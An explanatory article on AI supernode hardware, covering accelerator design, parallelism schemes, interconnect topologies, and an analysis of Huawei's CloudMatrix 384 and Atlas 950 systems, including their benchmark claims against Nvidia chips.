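# AI supernodes and the hardware that trains and serves frontier models

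## Why frontier models need many chips joined as one machine

An AI supernode is a group of specialised chips, often hundreds or thousands, joined by links fast enough for software to use them as one computer. Companies build supernodes to train and run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. The largest of these models do not fit in one chip's memory, and training one on a single chip would take centuries.

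Nvidia calls its AI chips GPUs, while Huawei uses the name NPU and Google uses TPU. The general term is accelerator, meaning a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers.

### Inside an accelerator

A chip, as the industry uses the word, is usually a package containing several pieces of silicon. The logic dies do the arithmetic. A single die can be no larger than about 850 square millimetres, according to the research group Epoch AI, so designers who want more computing power place two or more side by side. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies, sits next to the logic dies and holds the model and its working data. The interposer, a sheet of silicon underneath, carries data between memory and logic through thousands of fine copper wires. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU has two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM.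 Link ports send data out of the package to other chips.

Chip makers state arithmetic speed in operations per second, but the figure means little without the number format. BF16 uses two bytes (16 bits) per number, FP8 uses one byte and FP4 uses half a byte. Fewer bits make each number less precise (a 4-bit number can take only 16 values), but the model takes less memory and the arithmetic can run faster. Epoch AI lists Huawei's Ascend 950DT at 1 PFLOPS (10^15 operations per second) in FP8 and 2 PFLOPS in FP4.

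That doubling depends on the chip having circuits for the smaller format. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running a model with FP4 weights on an older AMD chip that lacks these circuits. The chip had to unpack the weights before multiplying, which became part of the bottleneck. Newer hardware doesn't always provide the gain either. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that multiplying FP4 numbers by FP8 numbers currently has the same peak speed as multiplying FP8 by FP8.

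### How many chips a model needs

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger model in that report, has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At 8 bits each they take 1.6 TB. Chips with 96 GB of memory could hold them only in a group of 17, and the group would have 32 GB left over for everything else. In practice software cannot fill a chip's memory to the brim. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, a survey of the networks inside supernodes, assume that 80% is usable, which raises the count to 21. (DeepSeek stores most of the weights in FP4, which roughly halves it again.)

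Training needs far more memory, because the chips must also store the corrections to each parameter and a running history of those corrections. Xu and colleagues allow 16 bytes per parameter when training with Adam, a common method. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters would therefore need 25.6 TB, the memory of 334 of the same chips.

Arithmetic sets a much higher minimum. Training takes about 6 × active parameters × tokens operations, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Each parameter takes part in two operations, a multiplication and an addition, as the model reads a token, and in about four more when the training program computes the corrections. The formula specifies active parameters because most of the largest models are now mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384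 routed experts per layer and uses six, so only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters are used for any one token, though all of them must still be held in memory.

DeepSeek trained the model on 33 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 9.7 × 10^24 operations. Nvidia's H100 peaks at 0.989 PFLOPS in BF16, but no real workload reaches that because chips wait for data and for each other. The share of the peak a workload reaches is its utilisation. At 40%, the figure Xu and colleagues use, one H100 would need about 780 years, and finishing in 60 days would take about 4,700 H100s. The rule ignores some of the work on long texts, but its estimate is roughly right for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model without experts. Xu and colleagues calculate that it needed 18,478 H100s, and Meta reported using more than 16,000.

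A trained model runs in two stages, prefill and decode. In prefill, the chips process all the prompt's tokens at once, so they use each weight fetched from memory in thousands of multiplications, and their arithmetic speed limits how fast they finish. In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, and with a single user the chips take far longer to read the weights than to compute with them. Each new token of DeepSeek-V4-Pro requires reading 49 GB of active weights at 8 bits. A chip with the Ascend 950DT's memory bandwidth of 4 TB/s would take 12 milliseconds to read them and 0.1 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. Spreading the weights over many chips lets the chips read them in parallel.

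Operators also decode for many users at once, so that each read of the weights serves all of them. Memory then runs short again, because the chips must store a record of each user's text, called the key-value cache. In *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) put the cache at about 1 GB per request for texts of 8,192 tokens on the older DeepSeek-V3. Sixty-four such requests, plus a chip's share of the model, nearly fill an 80 GB H100. DeepSeek has since shrunk the cache, and at a million tokens V4-Pro's is a tenth the size of V3.2's.

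### Five ways to divide the work

Once engineers split a model across many chips, the chips have to exchange results. How the model is split determines how much they exchange and how often.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer across a group of chips, typically eight or more. Each chip multiplies its slice of a table of weights and gets a partial answer. Before any chip can go on, the group must add the partial answers together and give every chip the sum, an operation called an all-reduce. Xu and colleagues assume two all-reduces per layer, or 252 in one pass through the 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B. When a group of eight chips processes 8,192 tokens, each chip sends about 470 MB per all-reduce.

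Sequence parallelism, also called context parallelism, splits a long document so that each chip handles one stretch of it. But the attention layers process each token using the keys and values of earlier tokens, which may be on other chips. The usual solution is an all-gather, in which every chip receives the keys and values held by all the others. In DeepSeek-V4, each chip first passes the last few entries of its stretch to the next chip, then compresses the entries it holds, and the chips gather only the compressed entries.

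Expert parallelism places the experts on different chips. In every layer, the router sends each token to the chips that hold its chosen experts, and those chips send back the results. Every chip may therefore need to send different data to every other chip, a pattern called all-to-all. DeepSeek-V4-Pro moves about 21.5 KB round trip for each expert a token uses. Each token uses six experts in each of 61 layers, so it can generate up to 7.9 MB of traffic in a single pass. The load is also uneven, because chips holding popular experts receive more tokens.

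Pipeline parallelism assigns each group of chips a different set of consecutive layers. Each group sends its output only to the next group, which sends corrections back during training, so there is little traffic between groups. However, the later groups sit idle until the first results reach them.

Data parallelism copies the whole arrangement and feeds each copy different text. At the end of each training step, every chip combines its corrections with those of the matching chips in the other copies, so that all copies stay identical. A training step of DeepSeek-V4-Pro covers up to 94.4 million tokens, so the whole run takes at least 350,000 steps. When the copies serve users, each copy answers its own users and exchanges nothing with the others.

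*UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues at Huawei, 2025) reports 4,992 tensor-parallel transfers for a model with 2 trillion parameters, compared with 64 for data parallelism and 26 for pipeline parallelism. Tensor and sequence parallelism together made up nearly all the traffic.

### The fast network and the slow one

Nearly every large AI cluster has two networks. The first joins chips through their maker's fastest links into groups called scale-up domains. The second, called the scale-out network, is slower and joins these domains to one another.

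A fast link that carries 900 GB/s in one direction moves 1 GB in 1.1 milliseconds. (Makers often add both directions together and would advertise this link as 1,800 GB/s.) One port on a current high-end network adapter carries 100 GB/s, according to Xu and colleagues, so it takes 10 milliseconds to move the same gigabyte, or longer if several chips share the port.

A nine-millisecond delay matters because it recurs in every layer. Eight Nvidia H200s, which have the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory, would take about 2.1 seconds at 40% utilisation to do the arithmetic for an 8,192-token prompt with Llama 3.1 405B. The 252 all-reduces add 0.13 seconds at 900 GB/s, and 1.2 seconds at 100 GB/s if the chips cannot compute and send data at the same time.

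In decode the messages shrink to 33 KB, so delay matters much more than bandwidth. Xu and colleagues calculate that generating 40 to 100 tokens per second requires each all-reduce to finish within roughly 4 to 10 microseconds. Choi and colleagues fitted a model to measurements on H100 servers and found a fixed start-up delay of 5.9 microseconds inside a server and 26.5 between servers. The delay between servers therefore exceeds the time limit before any data moves.

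Operators have therefore tended to keep tensor and expert parallelism inside one server, usually of eight chips, and to run pipeline and data parallelism over the slower network between servers (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*). A supernode is an attempt to lift that limit by extending the fast network across one rack or many.

It is less clear how large these domains should be. In a simulation in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), based on a run of a DeepSeek model on 256 GPUs, domains of four chips at 300 GB/s hid 53% of the communication behind computation. Domains of 32 chips at 1,800 GB/s hid 79%, and domains of 128 chips at 3,600 GB/s hid 81%, a small gain for the extra hardware, although the scale-out network also became faster at each step. DeepSeek calculates that, for V4-Pro, each GB/s of link bandwidth can hide the expert traffic of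 6.1 TFLOPS (trillion operations per second) of computing. A chip with 1 PFLOPS would then need about 163 GB/s, which is more than one ordinary network port delivers but far less than 900 GB/s. This holds only if there is enough computation to hide the traffic behind, which may not be the case when each chip serves few users.

### Three ways to wire chips together

The standard data-centre network is the Clos network, or fat-tree, in which chips connect to switches and those switches connect to further layers of switches. With enough switches the network is non-blocking, meaning that all chips can send at full speed at once to any receivers, as long as no two send to the same one. A related measure is bisection bandwidth, the data rate between two halves of a system when one half sends all it can to the other.

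This freedom is expensive. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) gives the standard formulas for a network with three layers of k-port switches, which connects k³/4 endpoints and uses k³/2 cables between switches. With 64-port switches, such a network connects 65,536 chips using 5,120 switches and 131,072 of these cables. *RailX* (2025) estimates $40,000 for a switch that could serve 64 ports at 100 GB/s, and $2,000 for an optical cable with its transceivers. At those prices, one 100 GB/s port per chip costs about $7,100 in switches and the cables between them. At 900 GB/s, the same design would cost about $64,000 per chip, more than the roughly $40,000 at which Epoch AI puts the price of a whole Nvidia B300. The fastest links therefore have to stay within smaller groups, where one layer of switches and short copper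 cables are enough.

A torus network connects chips directly to one another, without packet switches. In a three-dimensional torus, each chip has cables to six neighbours, and the last chip in every row connects back to the first. Most cables can be short, but data for a distant chip must pass through the chips in between and uses bandwidth on every link along the way.

In a full mesh, every chip has a direct cable to every other, so no data needs forwarding, but the number of cables grows with the square of the number of chips. Designers can use fewer cables by arranging the chips in a grid and fully connecting them only along each dimension. If each of 64 chips in an 8 × 8 grid is connected only to the others in its row and column, any chip can reach any other in at most two steps.

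The table compares these shapes for 64 chips, assuming each chip has the same total bandwidth, split evenly over its links. The switched design has 16 links per chip and 64-port switches, as in Choi et al.

| Shape | Links per chip | Cables | Switches | Longest path | Bisection bandwidth, relative to non-blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clos, one layer | 16 | 1,024 | 16 | 2 links, through a switch | 100% |
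| Torus, 4 × 4 × 4 | 6 | 192 | 0 | 6 links | 17% |
| Full mesh | 63 | 2,016 | 0 | 1 link | 51% |
| Full mesh in two dimensions, 8 × 8 | 14 | 448 | 0 | 2 links | 29% |

The torus often performs better than the last column suggests, because much of the traffic in training runs between neighbours and never crosses the middle of the machine. *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (McClure, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compares Clos and torus networks mathematically and finds that the torus always finishes an all-gather sooner, because each chip can receive over six links at once. With realistic link speeds, the torus finishes an all-to-all sooner only in groups of fewer than about 50 chips. It therefore becomes less suitable for models that rely on expert parallelism as the groups grow.

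Cable costs depend on distance. At these speeds, passive copper reaches about a metre and powered copper about ten. Longer links need optical fibre with a transceiver at each end, which Choi and colleagues price at 6.7 times copper for the same bandwidth. Liao and colleagues evaluate Huawei's multi-dimensional mesh using the company's own cost figures and simulations. They estimate that 87% of its cables are passive copper. Compared with a non-blocking Clos network, they calculate that the mesh uses 98% fewer large switches and 93% fewer optical modules, which cuts the network's share of the system's cost from 67% to 20%. Training speed stays within 7% of the Clos network's.

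Choi and colleagues, at Berkeley, reach a similar conclusion about serving. In their model of DeepSeek-V3 on H100-class chips, the torus and the mesh delivered 20.6% to 56.2% more output per dollar than the switched scale-up network. The switched network was still the fastest per chip in every case, and its lead was largest with short texts and a limit of 15 milliseconds per token. An operator short of land, power or chips therefore has a reason to pay for the switches, while one with plenty of land and power can make up for a cheaper network by buying more chips.

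## CloudMatrix 384, Huawei's first large supernode

In March 2025 Huawei launched the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, a supernode of up to 384 Ascend 910C chips. Huawei Cloud rents out the same machine as CloudMatrix 384, the name most outside writers use. Huawei chose a switched network, which is expensive, because its chips are individually weak. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) puts the 910C at about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell GPU. Huawei makes up for that by joining about five times as many chips as Nvidia puts in its 72-GPU rack.

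### From the chip to the racks

The 910C is a package of two identical logic dies and eight stacks of memory. According to Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, each die peaks at 376 TFLOPS in BF16 and reads its own 64 GB of memory at 1.6 TB/s. A whole chip therefore has 752 TFLOPS, 128 GB and 3.2 TB/s. The link between the two dies carries only 270 GB/s each way, and software generally treats the dies as separate devices. Huawei's *Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD*, a page of product documentation, counts each die as a processor, so by that count the CloudMatrix 384 would have 768 processors.

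Each die has 24 cube cores, which multiply matrices, and 48 vector cores, which do simpler work on lists of numbers. The cores can also calculate with 8-bit integers (INT8) at twice the speed of BF16. They have no circuits for FP8, which DeepSeek's models use.

Each node has eight 910C NPUs, four Kunpeng CPUs (Huawei's general-purpose processors) and seven switch chips. Four nodes fill a rack. The full supernode has twelve of these racks and four racks of switches, for a total of 48 nodes, 384 NPUs and 192 CPUs. Together, the NPUs have 49 TB of memory and a peak of 289 PFLOPS in BF16, which Huawei rounds up to 300.

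### Three networks

The fast network runs on UnifiedBus, Huawei's protocol for connecting processors, memory and switches. Each die has seven ports of 28 GB/s, one for each switch chip in its node. That gives 196 GB/s per die and 392 GB/s per chip in one direction.

The 16 dies in a node can together send 16 × 28 = 448 GB/s into each of the node's switch chips. Each switch chip has 16 links of 28 GB/s leading out of the node, also 448 GB/s in total, so traffic from the NPUs never has to queue there. The 16 links go to 16 different switches in a second layer. Each of those switches has 48 ports, one per node, which limits the design to 48 nodes and 384 NPUs. At that size, the network uses 336 switch chips in the nodes and 112 in the switch racks. Zuo and colleagues call the network non-blocking, which is true for traffic among the NPUs. However, the four CPUs in a node can send another 640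 GB/s, and by the paper's figures the outgoing links have no capacity left for that.

Signals travel through copper on the circuit board inside a node and through optical fibre between racks. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech to Huawei's annual conference, company executive Eric Xu (2025) said that copper cables can join two cabinets at most. Patel and colleagues count 6,912 optical transceivers of 400 gigabits per second, most of them for the fast network. That is consistent with the switch design, in which the two layers of switches need 5,376 links. If each transceiver serves two link ends, those links need 5,376 transceivers, or 14 per NPU.

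Nvidia had announced a similar system in 2022, with 256 H100s connected by two layers of switches and optical links. Patel and colleagues write that Nvidia never put it into production because it was too expensive, used too much power and was unreliable.

CloudMatrix 384 also has two networks slower than UnifiedBus. The scale-out network uses RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets network adapters move data between memories without involving the CPUs. It gives each NPU 50 GB/s, about an eighth of its UnifiedBus bandwidth. The other is the ordinary data-centre network, which carries users' requests, stored files and management traffic. It gives each node 50 GB/s, shared by eight NPUs.

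UnifiedBus also lets any NPU directly read and write the memory of any other NPU or CPU, even in another node. In tests by Zuo and colleagues, a die read from another die in its own node at 167 GB/s and from one in a different node at 164 GB/s. A small read took 1.2 microseconds within a node and 1.9 between nodes. *StrataCL* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap, with 170 GB/s and 0.7 microseconds within a node and 150 GB/s and 2.1 microseconds between nodes. Software that ignores the difference loses time, because the cores assigned to distant chips finish last and the others wait for them.

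Using the full bandwidth also ties up vector cores. Hu and colleagues, some of whom also work at Huawei, found that a die must devote half of its 48 vector cores to moving data to reach 95% of the network's peak. They wrote new communication software that avoids needless copies and hands some transfers to a separate copying engine. It raised the throughput of a production serving system 1.9 times, so the earlier software had left a lot of the machine's capacity unused.

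The whole system draws about 559 kW, including networking and storage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*, from heise online, gives about 560 kW. Either figure works out to 1.46 kW per NPU and is about four times the power draw of Nvidia's 72-GPU rack.

### Serving DeepSeek-R1

Zuo and colleagues tested the machine by serving DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. Each layer has 256 routed experts, eight of which process each token, and a shared expert that processes every token.

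The serving system used 256 of the 384 NPUs, split into a pool of 96 for prefill and a pool of 160 for decode. The main memory of the CPUs in the same nodes formed a third pool, which stored key-value caches from earlier requests. An operator can enlarge the prefill pool when prompts get longer, or the decode pool when answers get longer.

When a request arrives, a prefill group checks whether the caching pool already holds keys and values for the beginning of the prompt, as it may when a user continues a conversation. The group uses UnifiedBus to fetch any that are stored and computes the rest. It then sends the complete key-value cache to the decode pool over the RDMA network, which keeps this traffic from interfering with the decode chips.

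The caching pool speeds up prefill when prompts repeat. With 90% of the tokens already in the cache, prefill throughput was 2.28 times the rate without caching, and the first token of the answer arrived 59% sooner. Fetching from the cache over UnifiedBus gave up to 1.52 times the throughput of fetching over the data-centre network. Since every NPU can reach the pool at about the same speed, the scheduler can send a request to any free group, whereas many other serving systems try to send it back to the server that holds its cache.

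In prefill, each group has 16 NPUs, or 32 dies, and each die holds ten experts. Decode uses 320-way expert parallelism, with one expert on each of 320 dies. These experts comprise the 256 routed experts, 32 copies of the shared expert, and 32 duplicates of routed experts to reduce the load on the busiest ones. Each die therefore reads only one expert's weights per layer and doesn't run several experts in turn.

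The drawback is more all-to-all traffic. The sending die converts the 7,168 numbers that represent a token to INT8, and its vector cores write the resulting 7.5 KB message directly into the memory of the expert's die. The expert's output returns in BF16, which takes 14 KB. To hide the delay, the software splits the batch in two, so one half can go through attention while the experts process the other.

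The fast network helped most in sending tokens between dies and returning the results. With 256 dies, these steps took 152 and 149 microseconds respectively. DeepSeek's own software took 194 and 360 microseconds over RDMA on 256 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Splitting the batch in two to hide the communication delay raised Huawei's decode throughput by only 6% to 9%. The developers of SGLang, an open-source serving program, had reported a 35% gain from the same technique on H100s, where there was more delay to hide.

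Because the hardware lacked FP8 circuits, the engineers had to convert the model to INT8. INT8 values are evenly spaced, so one unusually large number in a table stretches the scale and leaves only a few coarse steps for all the others. The engineers searched for scaling factors that kept the error small, transformed the tables to spread out the extreme values, and left the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits. They then compared the INT8 model with DeepSeek's official service on 16 benchmarks. It scored higher on five and never trailed by more than 0.7 points.

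The decode pool produced 1,943 tokens per second per NPU with 96 requests per NPU and 4,096 tokens of text in each. Each user received a token every 49.4 milliseconds, just under the 50-millisecond limit. Under a 15-millisecond limit, each NPU could handle only eight requests, and its output fell to 538 tokens per second because each read of the weights served fewer users.

R1 can guess one extra token at each step and check it at the next. For the decode figures, Zuo and colleagues assumed that 70% of these guesses were right. If only half were right, the same hardware would produce about 1,710 tokens per second and take 56 milliseconds per token, which is over the limit.

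The system actually processed 5,655 tokens per second per NPU during prefill. The best-known figure, 6,688, is a projection that assumes the work is spread perfectly evenly over the experts.

### The comparison with Nvidia's chips

Zuo and colleagues claim that, per TFLOPS, both stages beat published results for the H100 and H800. The table gives their figures. DeepSeek published two sets of results for the H800, one in a blog post and one in a performance profile.

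| Stage | System | Tokens/s per chip | Tokens/s per TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 910C, as run | 5,655 | 3.76 |
| Prefill | 910C, perfect balance (projected) | 6,688 | 4.45 |
| Prefill | H100 with SGLang, as run | 6,288 | 3.18 |
| Prefill | H100 with SGLang, perfect balance (projected) | 7,417 | 3.75 |
| Prefill | H800, DeepSeek blog | 4,026 | 2.03 |
| Prefill | H800, DeepSeek profile | 7,839 | 3.96 |
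| Decode | 910C, 49 ms per token | 1,943 | 1.29 |
| Decode | H100 with SGLang, 56 ms per token | 2,172 | 1.10 |
| Decode | H800, DeepSeek blog, 50 ms per token | 1,850 | 0.93 |
| Decode | H800, DeepSeek profile, 50 ms per token | 2,325 | 1.17 |

The claim holds for decode, where the 910C beat the best H800 result by 10%. For prefill, the 910C's measured result beat SGLang on the H100 but not DeepSeek's profile, so the claim holds against every baseline only with the projected figure. Zuo and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's profile came from a nearly ideal spread of work. If so, the projected figure is the fairer comparison.

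But the measure makes the 910C look better than it is. When every system runs the same model, tokens per second per TFLOPS is utilisation in other units. The table divides throughput by peak 8-bit speed, about 1,500 TFLOPS for the 910C and 1,980 for the Nvidia chips. At two operations per active parameter, the 910C reached roughly 28% of its peak in prefill and the H100 roughly 24%. In decode, the 910C reached about 10%.

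The 910C has less compute than the H100 and H800 but similar memory bandwidth, at 3.2 TB/s compared with their 3.35 TB/s, so it will reach a higher utilisation. Decode depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and the 910C produced the fewest tokens per unit of bandwidth of the three chips. It produced about 610 tokens per second per TB/s, compared with about 650 for the H100 and about 690 for the H800 in DeepSeek's profile.

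Tests of single operations don't show an advantage for Huawei either. Its attention code reached 65.4% of peak arithmetic speed, while DeepSeek's code on the H800 reached 66.7%. When memory was the limit, Huawei's code reached 84.1% of peak bandwidth and DeepSeek's reached 89.6%.

Operators also care about output per chip. The 910C produced 10% less than the H100 in prefill as run and 11% less in decode, which is still a good result for a chip with three-quarters of the H100's peak speed. Tokens per TFLOPS does not measure cost per token, which depends on the prices of the chips, switches and electricity.

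The Nvidia baselines also used different software, and two of the three decode baselines used batches of 128 requests. Huawei took these results from other people's publications instead of running the Nvidia systems itself. A proper test would have one team tune both machines for the same traffic.

Huawei has since reported a higher decode rate, with a peak of 2,400 tokens per second per chip at about 50 milliseconds per token. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (xDeepServe team, 2025) describes the software behind this result, which runs the company's commercial service and can put attention and experts on separate chips. The length of prompts and answers can change such figures just as much. The system that Zuo and colleagues tested produced 2,733 tokens per second per chip when prompts and answers were 1,024 tokens each. In daily operation, the xDeepServe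 team usually aims for 35 milliseconds per token, which means smaller batches and less output per chip than at the peak.

Customers without Huawei's engineers may get much lower performance. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, served versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a single node with 16 Ascend 910 devices. Yu had to make twelve patches to the Ascend plug-in for vLLM, a widely used serving program, and turn off several features that would have raised throughput, because they produced errors. Under sustained load, low-level faults repeatedly crashed the service. The least stable feature was guessing extra tokens, which the 1,943 figure relies on. Yu eventually got correct answers. Yu used a different model and different software, so these results don't refute Huawei's measurements, but they suggest that those measurements depended on careful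 tuning by the manufacturer.

### How many Huawei has deployed

In September 2025 Eric Xu said Huawei had deployed more than 300 Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoDs for over 20 customers, in sectors such as internet services, telecoms and manufacturing. A year later Huawei put the number of 910C supernodes at more than 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

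Huawei gave both counts in supernodes, not chips. A thousand full supernodes would contain 384,000 chips and draw about 560 MW. The real number of chips could be well below that, because Huawei also offers configurations with fewer than 384 chips.

Large supernodes do let a cloud company that divides them among many customers allocate a greater share of its chips. Zuo and colleagues simulated this using records of real jobs. When jobs needed blocks of about ten closely linked NPUs on average, a 384-NPU supernode could keep over 94% of its chips allocated, compared with less than 91% for a 224-NPU supernode.

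## What the Atlas 950 combines, as announced and as sold

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD succeeds CloudMatrix 384. When Eric Xu announced it in September 2025, he described a machine with up to 8,192 new Ascend 950DT chips. The version on sale a year later has at most 1,024, each with a third less memory than announced. Some articles still quote the larger number of chips.

### A smaller chip than the 910C

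Huawei makes two versions of the Ascend 950, the 950PR and the 950DT, with the same logic silicon but different memory. Each package has two logic dies, which Epoch AI puts at about 400 square millimetres each, compared with about 665 for those in the 910C. Huawei likely made the dies smaller to improve yield, the share of dies that work. Defects fall fairly evenly over a silicon wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, but for the 950 Huawei depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, whose process is less mature.

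An example from Epoch AI shows how much a smaller die helps. If 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, the same defect density would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. By the same rule, about 18% of dies the size of the 910C's would work, and about 35% of dies the size of the 950's. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer would yield roughly 3.3 times as many working 950 dies as 910C dies. The 70% is an assumption, so the ratio matters more than the percentages.

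TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) judged that SMIC's N+3, the process Huawei uses for the 950, would not be viable for data-centre chips. The firm had taken apart a phone chip made on N+3 and expected that too few of the much larger data-centre chips would work. Huawei has shipped the 950 anyway, though this doesn't prove that the yields are good.

Huawei's product page for the Atlas 950 gives totals for a cabinet of 64 chips, which work out to 486 TFLOPS per chip in BF16, 35% less than the 910C's 752. The new chip has 40% less logic area, which makes it slower than the old one for training in BF16. The page's totals also work out to 919 TFLOPS per chip in FP8 and 1,783 in FP4, which are 8% and 11% below the 1 and 2 PFLOPS that Xu announced.

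### New number formats and a new way to program

The 950 makes up for some of this with circuits for smaller number formats. It can calculate in FP8 directly, so engineers no longer have to convert models such as DeepSeek-R1 to INT8, as they did for the 910C.

It also supports MXFP8 and MXFP4, industry formats in which each block of 32 numbers has its own scaling factor, so one unusually large number reduces precision only in its own block. A fourth format, HiF8, is Huawei's own. Xu claimed it is nearly as precise as a 16-bit number and about as efficient as FP8.

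Huawei also changed the cores that do everything other than matrix multiplication. Earlier Ascend chips used SIMD (single instruction, multiple data), in which one instruction processes a whole block of numbers. SIMD takes little silicon, but programmers must first arrange their data in blocks. The 950 adds SIMT (single instruction, multiple threads), in which the programmer writes code for a single item and the chip runs many copies of it at once, each of which can fetch data from a different place. CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, uses SIMT, so programmers used to Nvidia's chips will find the 950 more familiar than earlier Ascend chips. They still have to adapt their code to CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA. Epoch AI points out that Huawei used silicon for SIMT even while it was shrinking the dies.

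Huawei also cut the smallest amount of data the chip reads from memory at once, from 512 bytes to 128. Previously, a program that needed 128 bytes from a random location had to fetch 512 and discard three-quarters of them. Scattered reads are common in recommendation systems, which look up a few entries in very large tables.

### Two versions with different memory

The 950PR is for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT is for decode and training. The table gives the specifications Xu announced, with the 910C for comparison.

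| | 910C | 950PR | 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 128 GB | 128 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Name of the memory | HBM | HiBL 1.0 | HiZQ 2.0 |
| Planned release | on sale | first quarter of 2026 | fourth quarter of 2026 |

A weight stored in one byte takes part in two operations for each token. At 1 PFLOPS and 1.6 TB/s, the 950PR must therefore process at least 310 tokens with every weight it reads, or memory bandwidth will limit its speed. The 950DT needs about 125. A prompt of several thousand tokens easily exceeds both numbers, at least in the parts of the model that every token passes through. The 950PR's slower memory is a serious disadvantage in decode, where reading the active weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes 31 milliseconds, compared with 12 on a 950DT.

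Xu called both kinds of memory HBM. Epoch AI doubts that the 950PR uses HBM. Its memory probably resembles LPDDR, the cheaper and slower type used in phones. A purported photograph of the chip shows memory modules too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Chinese HBM was scarce when production of the 950PR began in early 2026, so splitting the product line let Huawei save the HBM for the 950DT.

### One cabinet

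The basic unit of the Atlas 950 is a cabinet with 64 Ascend 950DTs and 16 Kunpeng 950 CPUs of up to 96 cores each. It has twice as many NPUs as a CloudMatrix rack, but only one CPU for every four NPUs instead of one for every two. *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology site IT168, reports that the cabinet holds NPU blades and CPU blades rather than separate servers. The two kinds of blade sit at right angles and plug directly into one another, so no large circuit board is needed at the back to connect them.

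According to the product page, a cabinet peaks at 31.1 PFLOPS in BF16, 58.8 in FP8 and 114.1 in FP4. It draws about 100 kW and uses both liquid and air cooling. It weighs 1.7 tonnes and covers 0.84 square metres, so the floor has to support about two tonnes per square metre. Customers whose buildings have no liquid cooling can buy a smaller air-cooled supernode, the Atlas 850E, which fits in standard cabinets. According to 陶, it is sold with up to 96 chips.

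A cabinet's power is 1.56 kW per NPU, slightly more than the 1.46 kW for CloudMatrix, although the CloudMatrix figure includes the switch racks. The Atlas 950 needs 3.2 kW per PFLOPS of BF16, compared with 1.9 kW for CloudMatrix. In FP4, which CloudMatrix's 910C lacks, it needs 0.9 kW per PFLOPS. These figures may slightly overstate the Atlas 950's power use, since the page also mentions a 100 kW power supply and the cabinet may normally draw less than that.

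### The announced machine and the one on sale

The largest Atlas 950 on the product page has 16 of these cabinets. The version Xu described had 128, plus 32 cabinets for communications equipment, and took up about 1,000 square metres.

| | Announced, September 2025 | Product page, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NPUs, at most | 8,192 | 1,024 |
| Compute cabinets | 128 | 16 |
| HBM per NPU | 144 GB | 96 GB |
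| HBM in total | 1,180 TB | 98 TB |
| HBM bandwidth per NPU | 4 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Peak in FP8 | 8 EFLOPS | 0.94 EFLOPS |
| Peak in FP4 | 16 EFLOPS | 1.83 EFLOPS |
| Link bandwidth per NPU, one way | 1 TB/s | 0.84 TB/s |

The totals on the right are the page's cabinet figures multiplied by 16. Huawei rounds the compute totals up to 1 and 2 EFLOPS. It gives the announced memory as 1,152 TB because it counts 1,024 GB as a terabyte.

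The machine on sale thus has an eighth of the announced chips and a twelfth of the announced memory. It is still larger than CloudMatrix 384, using 2.7 times as many chips to provide 1.7 times the BF16 compute, twice the HBM and 3.3 times the total memory bandwidth.

Epoch AI reports that Huawei lists 96 GB and 144 GB versions of the 950DT, with the same bandwidth, and expects the chips shipped in 2026 to have 96 GB. The 48 GB difference matters most in decode. At 4 TB/s, a chip can read all 96 GB in 24 milliseconds. If each user can wait 50 milliseconds for a token, memory capacity limits the number of users long before bandwidth does. With 144 GB, a full read would take 36 milliseconds, and the operator could serve more users with the same compute and links. Under a 15-millisecond limit, the larger memory would help much less, because the chip could read only 60 GB in that time.

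Huawei also advertises 256 TB of "unified global memory addressing" for the 1,024-chip machine. At 96 GB per chip, the HBM comes to 98 TB, and even 144 GB per chip would give only 147 TB. With 96 GB chips, most of the 256 TB must therefore be something else, and the CPUs' main memory is the obvious candidate. Each cabinet has up to 192 memory slots that take 64 GB each, for a maximum of 12.3 TB per cabinet and 197 TB across sixteen cabinets. Adding the 98 TB of HBM brings the total to 295 TB, which is more than Huawei advertises.

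Neither sum gives 256 TB, which is probably the range of addresses the chips can use, however much memory the customer installs. Huawei counts a terabyte as 2^40 bytes, so 256 TB is exactly 2^48 bytes, the most that a 48-bit address can cover.

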